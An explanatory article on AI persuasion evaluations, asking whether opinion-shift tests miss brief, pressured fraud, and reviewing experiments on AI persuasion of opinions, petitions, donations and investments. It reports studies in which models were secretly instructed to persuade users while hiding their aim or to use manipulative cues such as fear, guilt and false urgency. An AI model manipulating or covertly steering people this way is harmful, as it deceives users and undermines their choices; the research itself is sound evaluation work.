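# Short, high-pressure persuasion and what AI manipulation evaluations measure

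## The criticism and the terms needed to test it

AI persuasion evaluations test how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can change what people think or do. Developers run them before they release a model, and university and government researchers run them to learn how the ability is growing. In a common design, a volunteer rates an opinion, talks with the model and rates the opinion again, and the shift between the two ratings is the score. One criticism of these tests is that many frauds need no shift of opinion, only one hurried act, such as a click on a link or a bank transfer. A model could be good at getting people to act in a hurry without being good at long argument, or the other way round.

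An experiment on political opinion and an ordinary telephone fraud show the contrast. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, then had them chat by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. The typical chat lasted about 15 minutes. Participants then rated the same stance again, and their answer did not commit them to doing anything.

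Suppose a woman gets a call from a man who says he works for her bank. He tells her that thieves are emptying her account and that she has ten minutes to move her savings to a "safe" one. She has no opinion about safe accounts and may half doubt the caller, but if she makes the transfer, the fraud has worked. Changing her mind that evening may not bring the money back.

### Persuasion, manipulation and compliance

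Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, hiding the influencer's aim.

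The division is hard to apply in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede with the example of a fitness coach who cites health research and shames the client's body in the same conversation. Urgency cues, which say the target must act soon, and scarcity cues, which say an offer or item is limited, are not manipulative in themselves. A real bank employee who reports a real theft and asks for a quick decision is stating a fact. Akbulut and colleagues therefore list *false* urgency or scarcity among the eight manipulative cues they look for in a model's messages. El-Sayed and colleagues class threats as coercion, which they treat as separate from persuasion. But a fraudster can go from "your account is at risk" to "you will be arrested" in one call, so a test of pressured calls would have to cover both manipulation and coercion.

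Compliance means doing what is asked, whether or not one's opinion has changed. It matters most in social engineering, which is deceiving people into giving access, information or money. NIST's *social engineering* entry, in the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several official definitions, all about what the victim reveals or what the attacker obtains. NIST treats phishing as a form of social engineering in which the attacker sends a message posing as someone trustworthy. The usual measure of its success is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. Belief still plays a part, since the woman on the phone has to think the caller might be from her bank. But that belief is about who is speaking, and a rating of agreement with a policy does not measure it.

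A test can also measure a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, which is how much its messages change what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately and found that a model that manipulates more often is not reliably more effective.

### Three times inside one word

An evaluation's horizon is the period over which it allows influence to take effect and measures the result. The term combines three quantities that can vary independently.

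Contact time is the total time during which the persuader and target interact. The criticism would be weak if it were about contact time alone, because a 15-minute policy chat and a 10-minute call from someone posing as a bank officer are similar in length.

Decision time is the time a person has, or believes they have, before they must act. The encounters do differ in decision time. The caller invented the ten-minute deadline, but the woman's belief in it is enough to stop her ringing the bank or asking her son. Long contact can also end in a short decision time, as when a swindler spends weeks winning someone's trust and then demands money by that night.

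Persistence is how long an effect lasts after contact ends. An election campaign needs its effect to last until polling day, while a fraud needs it to last until the payment has gone through. On persistence, then, a rating taken straight after a chat is, if anything, a better match for fraud than for politics. Critics who call today's tests "long-horizon" therefore have to say which time they mean, and their case is strongest on decision time.

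### Four claims

The criticism breaks into four claims, and evidence could support some and refute others.

1. Current evaluations score sustained argument. Anyone can check this by reading the test designs, and it looks at least partly right. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that compares the risks of leading models, counts a significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, describes harmful manipulation as arising "particularly through multi-turn interactions". Akbulut and colleagues had participants exchange at least five turns with the model. They also invited participants to sign petitions and give up part of a cash bonus, however, so the claim does not hold for every test.

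2. Much serious harm comes from brief, pressured encounters. Loss records could settle this, provided they show how long the contact lasted and how fast the victim had to decide. "Much" needs pinning down too, since the kind of fraud with the most victims need not be the kind that takes the most money.

3. Pressure works by different means, so scores from argument do not carry over. There is some reason to suspect this. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage of AI over human persuaders to the large quantity of information it delivers at speed: the AI's replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for elite debaters, a group of semifinalists, finalists and champions from big international tournaments. Someone on the phone with ten minutes to save her money cannot take in replies of 294 words. Still, different means do not guarantee different winners. General skill with language may help a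 model in both settings, and only a test of the same models in both could show whether it does.

4. AI makes brief encounters more dangerous. The comparison here is with fraud as it was before AI. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why AI changes the risk of persuasion: a model can adjust its approach to each reply, it can work in small steps over prolonged interactions, and no human being reviews most of what it writes. Only the prolonged interactions require a long contact time. Hackenburg and colleagues mention another reason, that AI could free scammers from the shortage of human workers. If that is the main danger, changing the length of the test conversation will not reveal it, because a score per conversation leaves out how many conversations a fraudster can afford.

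Even if the tests score argument and hurried frauds do most of the damage, the tests could still serve as a stand-in, as long as the models that argue best are also the ones that pressure best. The EU code uses the term "external validity" for results that are good enough to stand in for a model's behaviour outside the test. Whether AI makes brief encounters more dangerous is a separate question. If it does not, hurried fraud is still a serious problem, but more for banks and the police than for people who test AI models.

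### Who attacks whom

A threat model is a statement of who attacks whom, by what means, and what harm follows. Arguments about AI persuasion often mix two threat models.

A person can use AI to defraud a stranger by having a model write the messages or do the talking, even though the stranger never chose to deal with an AI. A model can also manipulate its own user, such as someone who asked a chatbot for advice about savings, by steering them towards a choice they would otherwise reject.

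These cases need different measurements. A fraudster will tell the model to apply pressure, so its propensity to do so unasked hardly matters. Evaluations of fraud should measure whether the model refuses and how much more the fraudster can steal with it than without it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for judging severe risks from its models, similarly bases its limits for misuse on the harm added relative to a baseline without generative AI. When a model manipulates its own user, propensity matters a great deal, since the model may be doing so unasked. A telephone fraudster may get only one call, while a chatbot can talk with the same person every day for months, so the complaint about short encounters applies mainly to fraud.

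El-Sayed and colleagues cover both the model as manipulator and the model as a tool for other people's influence campaigns. Akbulut and colleagues tested only the first, so a reassuring result from their experiments would not show that the model is useless to a fraudster. The boundary between the two cases is blurred, though, because the researchers gave their model a hidden goal to pursue, and a crooked investment firm could do the same with its customer chatbot.

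### When a wrong horizon matters

A test can have the wrong time horizon and still be useful. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. The error matters when it changes the ranking of models or tactics, or a decision to release a model.

A ranking of models by persuasiveness can change with the score used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives two scores for the same six models in the same experiment, the average shift of opinion and the rate of successful persuasion. The Doubao model has a higher average shift than Qwen3-Max, 3.64 against 3.25, but the lowest success rate of the six, 82.2 per cent against 95.5 for Qwen3-Max. If changing the score can change which model ranks as more persuasive, replacing a calm chat with a ten-minute deadline may well change the ranking too, and could reverse it.

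The ranking of tactics might also change under time pressure. In the chats that Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to fear were associated with less change of belief. If fear does work on people who think they have only ten minutes, a developer who relied on this result to make fear a low priority for safety training would be making a mistake.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before it first goes to outside users. It compares the model with "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches one of the levels for misuse may go to outside users only after reviewers have judged the remaining risk acceptable. The level for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory, is the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings "over the course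 of interactions with the model". When Google DeepMind (2026) announced the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in March, it presented them alongside this level. If the tests contained only unhurried conversations, a model that is especially effective in short, pressured encounters might therefore be assessed as below the level.

Google DeepMind also gives the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" as one reason against costlier protection of such models from theft. A ten-minute fraud is only a partial counterexample, because the framework is about severe harm and a single fraud does not cause harm on that scale. Critics would have to show that many small frauds add up to severe harm faster than banks and the public can adapt.

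### How to read the results

A control group is a set of participants who do not get the treatment being tested, so their results show what would have happened without it. The measured effect depends on what they get instead. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of the AI conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. The effect sizes in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

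A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, or between two ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise from 50 to 55 is five percentage points, but it is also a ten per cent increase.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The estimated improvement from coaching the debaters was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That interval includes zero, so the coaching may have had no effect.

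The odds of an outcome are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If 50 of 100 people sign a petition after talking with an AI and 20 of 100 sign in the control group, the odds are 1 and 0.25 and the odds ratio is 4, even though only two and a half times as many people signed. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so a confidence interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference between the groups.

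## Experiments that measure changes of opinion

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. These experiments are useful for checking the claim that current evaluations score sustained argument, because the researchers report how long people talked, what the AI wrote and, in some cases, how much of the effect remained months later.

### The standard design

Participants rate an opinion before and after a conversation. A computer randomly assigns each of them to talk with a persuader or to join a control group that chats about something harmless, such as dogs or homework.

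The control group is necessary because people's answers drift even when nobody argues with them. A person may think harder about the question the second time, or click a few points further along the scale. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked with the persuader, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so both should drift by the same 2 points, and the other 10 points are the persuader's effect.

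Participants have signed up for paid research and are willing to sit through a conversation that many people would walk away from.

### A conversation against a single message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used this design in three experiments with 76,977 participants, counting some people more than once. All were adults in the UK. Across the experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns and could stop there, but the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes.

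Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a later model, a message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more.

This is evidence, as the researchers say, that conversation persuades better than a fixed text. But about two-thirds of the effect came from a fixed text that takes roughly a minute to read, so an AI can shift opinions a good deal without sustained contact.

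### Why the number of claims matters

The researchers also varied how the models argued by giving each one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The most effective instruction, to present facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Models that first drew out the participant's own views, or that appealed to the participant's moral values, did worse than models given that basic instruction. None of the eight instructions called for urgency, scarcity or fear, so the experiments cannot show how those tactics compare.

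To see why facts worked, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so talkative or agreeable participants cannot explain the pattern. However, the instructions differed in more than the number of claims, so the result does not prove that adding one fact to an otherwise identical chat would increase persuasion by 0.30 points.

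Another AI model fact-checked the claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate overall, but the share fell when models tried to include more information. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of false claims rose slightly, but it became no more persuasive.

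That result is hard to apply to fraud. In an argument about tax or immigration, no single claim usually decides the matter, and a speaker can offer many small reasons. A caller who poses as a bank employee depends on one false claim, that he works for the bank. He may need few others once the person he calls believes it, and more facts about account security may not help him if she doesn't.

### AI against expert persuaders

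*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later retitled) reports four experiments in which the elite debaters mentioned earlier took part. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The median policy conversation had 6 turns, and the median duration was 14 minutes.

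The researchers tried to give the human side a fair chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. For the third experiment, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

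The table gives the results that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report for opinions, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

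None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated individual effect above the average for AI. AI also led on all ten policy issues.

### The speed test

The second experiment is the most relevant to short encounters. In its first part, debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that showed them their old conversations, how much each one had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any given point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

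In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds for each 54-word reply, while the AI sent its 294 words in under a second. So the researchers then told the AI to keep its messages to about the debaters' length, and their software delayed each of its replies by a varying time that averaged 92 seconds.

Language models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers corrected the instruction every day. Let E be the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the planned conversations already finished. The new target was

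(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If the goal were 51 words per message and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the target for the second half would be (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words, to bring the overall average back to 51. The slowed AI actually averaged 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59.

With length and speed limited in this way, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI at full speed beat the slowed AI by 4.2 points. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell only about half as far. These results fit the explanation that AI wins by delivering more information.

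At the 2025 experiments' rate of 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. This is probably because later claims add less than earlier ones, and the 2025 rate came from conversations with fewer claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, a scale on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. If that holds generally, the first few claims produce much of the effect, and a persuader who has only a few minutes loses less of it than the word count suggests.

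Researchers don't yet know why making more claims is more persuasive. The effects of separate claims may add up, or a larger number may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. This last possibility matters for the criticism of these tests, because part of the score for "argument" would then come from a mental shortcut, and people in a hurry use shortcuts too.

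### What the speed result implies for short encounters

Suppose a fraudster has ten minutes and works by text. A person who types like the debaters can send about six replies, or roughly 340 words, even if the victim answers instantly. An AI can send a full page at once, so the victim's reading speed becomes the limit. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 294-word reply takes a little over a minute to read. The AI's advantage over a human writer might therefore grow as time runs out.

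The AI's advantage over skilled humans in text should shrink or disappear on the telephone. English speakers typically manage around 150 words a minute, and an AI voice that went much faster would be hard to follow, so human and AI callers can get through about the same number of words. Both would still deliver information about four times as fast as the debaters typed it, so the speed test gives no reason to think that an AI caller would be weak. Experiments with AI telephone calls are a better guide to what happens on the phone.

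No experiment has tested either inference directly. Every conversation was in text, and no group of participants had a deadline, since the software ended a chat only after either side had been inactive for four minutes. The speed test also changed both the length of the messages and the wait between them. A fraudster in a hurry would probably send short messages quickly, but no group received short, quick messages from an AI. To find out which change removed the AI's lead, researchers would have to add that group and another that received long messages slowly.

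The wait itself could matter, because a pause of a minute and a half gives the other person time to think of objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to question what they read. If so, these unhurried chats contained a mild, unintended form of time pressure. The researchers expected opinions formed with less thought to fade faster, but the AI's effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders. This result counts somewhat against the idea but does not rule it out.

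### Ten minutes and a real donation

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Others chatted about a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 5 turns and 10 minutes.

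People who had talked with the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most of this difference came from donors giving more, though the share of people who gave anything was also 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

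The donation experiment is the closest of the four to a fraud, because it ends in a payment straight after a short conversation. It also addresses the objection that people may move an opinion slider to please the researcher without meaning it. But it differs greatly from fraud, because participants were giving away a £1 bonus, the charity was real, and nobody told them they had to decide at once. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, which is rational persuasion if the facts are right. Success in this experiment therefore does not show that the same model could frighten someone into emptying an account. The three opinion experiments also do not predict the donation result, since other research has found that a model's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on actions.

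### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All the conversations in the experiments above lasted minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested much longer contact. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

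For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. A second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

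Velez and colleagues divide each shift in opinion by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average, so that effects can be compared across different scales. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval that just reaches zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. The covert campaign shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

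Part of the explanation is that many people never heard the covert arguments. Only 60 per cent of the group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people who heard the chatbot argue its side, they divided the overall effect by the share of people the secret instruction had reached in this way (51 percentage points). The result is about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

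This comparison doesn't show that covert persuasion fails because it is covert, since the two treatments also differed in other ways that could each explain part of the gap. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, against 212 in the open chat. The open chat was also about nothing else, and participants gave their opinion immediately afterwards, when its effect was freshest.

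An earlier trial on the same chatbot suggests that a focused discussion matters more for persuasion than an openly stated purpose. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The secret instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income. The topic and the comparison group were different, so comparing the two effects gives only a rough measure of how much focus matters, but the trial does show that an AI can persuade people while hiding its aim.

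More weeks of contact did not mean more influence, since one focused conversation had far more effect than two months of passing remarks. But Velez and colleagues did not test the kind of contact in which a swindler spends weeks winning someone's trust. There, every message serves the plan, and the demand for money comes at the end. Their result is therefore not evidence that such swindles are ineffective.

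### Argument, but only minutes of it

The claim that current evaluations score sustained argument is partly right for these experiments, which do score argument. In the three policy experiments of 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told every AI persuader to lead with information, because that had worked best in 2025. The scores therefore measure how persuasive a model is when it has room to explain, not how well it can persuade with short, alarming messages.

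The word "sustained" is harder to defend. Of these studies, only the eight-week trial involved long contact, and in that trial the long contact had the least effect. The experiments also did not require participants to decide quickly. A participant who was still unsure at the end could leave the rating unchanged and lose nothing, while the woman on the phone believes she will lose her savings if she hesitates.

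The remedy may therefore be fairly simple. Researchers could keep the conversation the same length and give some randomly chosen participants a deadline and something to lose. A difference between the groups would then be due to the pressure rather than the short conversation.

### Why persistence matters for votes and little for payments

An experimenter also has to choose when to take the last measurement, and the effects shrink a great deal over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with participants in their policy experiments 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the chat to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

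The time of measurement can also change which method looks best. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again. A conversation with GPT-4o had initially moved these participants' opinions by 8.8 points, of which 3.2 remained. The 200-word message had moved its readers' opinions by 6.1 points, of which 3.0 remained. The conversation's clear lead had therefore shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.2, although the estimate for the message is imprecise and either method could still have a modest lead.

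If someone talks with a political campaign's chatbot in January and votes in November, only about a seventh of the original effect may be left. The campaign could try again closer to the election, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Velez and colleagues planned to measure how long the effect of their open conversation lasted, but dropped the second survey because the covert effect was so small.

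A fraudster who asks for an instant transfer may need the effect to last only seconds. If the bank holds the money overnight, the victim has to keep believing the story until morning, so persistence over hours can matter even when persistence over months does not. Fraudsters who come back for a second and third payment also need the victim to keep believing between payments.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the same people a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI conversation nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on the new decision, but the first donations had already been made.

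## Experiments that measure what people do

Some researchers have asked participants for a signature, an email address, part of their pay or a few extra minutes, as well as an opinion. The donation experiment with the professional canvassers was one of these, but its AI used only one approach. Other experiments compare several approaches, so they can show whether the conversations that change opinions most also produce the most action. If they do, opinion scores could be used in place of tests of compliance.

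### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants chatted by text with an AI model for an average of about five turns and seven minutes. The model had instructions to get them to sign a particular petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The petitions were real and came from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Woodland Trust and Refugee Action. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

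To sign, people had to open a separate web page, type their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. A simple phishing page collects much the same details, but these participants had good reason to trust the form because they reached it through a paid research study.

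In the first experiment, in September 2025, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The researchers had also changed the instructions and two of the eight petitions, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more persuasive.

The first experiment also measured three other actions. Participants who had talked with the persuasive AI gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let that organisation keep the money they had raised, rather than switch it to another charity. The effect was weakest on the most tedious task, clicking on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant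 once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

### Opinions and signatures moved separately

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions of the conversation, made by combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The second had eight versions, one for each persuasion strategy. For each version, the researchers estimated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it.

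The correlation coefficient, r, between the two sets of effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither value is distinguishable from zero. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that signing rose exactly in step with support and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

These correlations are less certain than the number of participants suggests, because each version of the conversation counts as only one data point. The standard way to get an interval is to convert r into

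z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n data points. Converting the ends of the interval back gives a range from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. So the results count against opinion scores being an excellent guide to signing, but they are compatible with a moderate relationship, and the second experiment even with a strong one.

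Across the same 15 and 8 versions, participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with changes in support for the petition (r = 0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing it (r = −0.15 and −0.16). Eight data points were therefore enough to detect a strong correlation.

The direct comparisons between strategies are firmer evidence, because about 1,000 randomly chosen people received each strategy. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to sign raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge raised it by 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the other strategies was the most effective, raising signing by 23.7 points.

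Some of the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies is probably due to chance. The researchers' test for differences between strategies gave a value of 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7, so by a common rule of thumb roughly a third of the variation is noise. A developer who used opinion scores to choose which tactic to guard against would have picked the wrong one. But because every strategy worked, the developer would have underestimated the danger only modestly.

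The AI changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, but it increased signing mainly among those who already had. These supporters needed a prompt to act more than they needed reasons. The woman whose caller says he is from her bank is similar in one respect. She already wants her savings to be safe, so the caller has to convince her that they are in danger but doesn't have to change what she wants.

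### What the petition study leaves open about pressure

The petition study supports the claim that scores from argument do not carry over to pressure, at least for easy actions. Facts were the best way to change minds but the worst way to get signatures. The study provides much less evidence about the proposed reason, that pressure works by different means, because none of the eight strategies gave people a deadline.

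The strategies closest to high-pressure persuasion were one that used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage, and one that asked people to imagine regretting that they had not signed. The instruction to give facts also told the model to argue for the "importance and urgency of the cause", but a cause such as nuclear disarmament can be urgent without a deadline for signing the petition.

Signing a petition also carried little risk. A participant who signed by mistake would get some unwanted emails, while a mistaken bank transfer could cost someone her savings. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests of more serious decisions, such as vaccination. People may need more convincing before they take a bigger risk, in which case argument would matter more for a bank transfer than for a petition. Fraudsters might also rely on urgency to stop victims from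 thinking about the risk. The petition results cannot show which of these is right.

A developer testing a new model also wants to know whether the model that argues best is the best at getting people to act. The correlations do not show this directly, because they mix differences between models with differences between instructions. In the second experiment, results were broadly similar across the four models, so there may have been little difference between them that an opinion test could miss.

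### Money at stake in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately, and gave participants more varied ways to act. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person dealt with either public policy, investment or health supplements.

In the policy part, participants could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. In the investment part, they divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars, or 100,000 rupees, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and either keep a small real bonus or stake it on their chosen strategy. In the health part, they could ask for a health adviser or spend part of their bonus on a trial supply of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

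The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both AI groups. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive people or make up facts. The third group read the one-sided cards. The table shows the percentage of each group that took each action, calculated from the study's participant counts. The odds ratios compare the group whose AI was told to manipulate with the group that read the cards.

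| Action | Cards | AI not told to manipulate | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a policy petition | 33.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Ask for a financial adviser | 17.0 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Invest the bonus | 52.1 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Ask for a health adviser | 20.4 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
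| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The AI clearly outperformed the cards on two of the six actions, signing a petition and investing the bonus. It had more effect on beliefs, especially about investment. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65 per cent switched after talking with the AI told to manipulate, compared with 35 per cent after reading the cards. On health, the same AI also changed more minds than the cards did, but it had no detectable effect on what people paid for.

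Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or US to take the policy and health actions, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. These figures include people who only read the cards, so they reflect differences between the populations rather than the AI's effect. Even so, they are a reason not to use belief scores from one country to predict behaviour in another.

These tests are limited as evidence about fraud because they measure whether people act on an opinion, and a fraud victim may comply despite her doubts. The petition always matched the view the participant held at the end, so a person who still opposed a policy could not give in and sign in favour of it. Likewise, participants in the investment test were asked to put money behind a strategy they had just chosen.

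The researchers also did not let participants leave the browser window, because otherwise they could have looked up the invented campaign groups and found nothing. A telephone fraudster similarly prevents victims from checking claims by keeping them on the line. The restriction applied to the card readers too, so it does not explain the AI's lead, but it may have made every group easier to persuade.

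### More manipulation, but no more action

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another AI model check every reply in the policy conversations for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had told the model being tested to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. The extra cues made no detectable difference to whether participants changed their minds, signed or donated.

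Across the three subjects, the researchers compared the two AI groups on 12 outcomes and found significant differences on three, all of which concerned beliefs rather than actions. A small effect on action is still possible, since the AI told to manipulate won 1.5 points more petition signatures, with a margin of error of roughly four points. The cues were also not the only difference between the two sets of instructions, because only one set told the model not to deceive.

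The cue counts are rough. The AI judge was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 57 per cent of deliberately difficult cases, not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

False urgency or scarcity is the cue that matters most for hurried fraud. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency as pressing someone to decide or act "by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". This definition doesn't require the time limit to be invented, so a judge that followed it literally could count a genuine deadline as false urgency.

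The researchers don't report how often false urgency appeared, either in the text or in the appendices. They name fear, guilt, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging outsiders) as the most frequent cues, so urgency was less common than these. They report no link between urgency and any outcome, and they calculated correlations only for cues with more than 100 observations. The study therefore provides no usable estimate of the effect of false urgency.

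Policy conversations were also an unpromising place to look for false urgency, because it is hard to invent a deadline for having an opinion on high-speed rail. It is easy to tell an investor that a fund closes tonight, but the researchers did not count cues in the investment conversations because they had checked the judge's accuracy only on policy.

### Why a correlation is not an effect

Akbulut and colleagues found that, among the more common cues, appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging outsiders and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the participant correlated with more. No cue correlated significantly with action.

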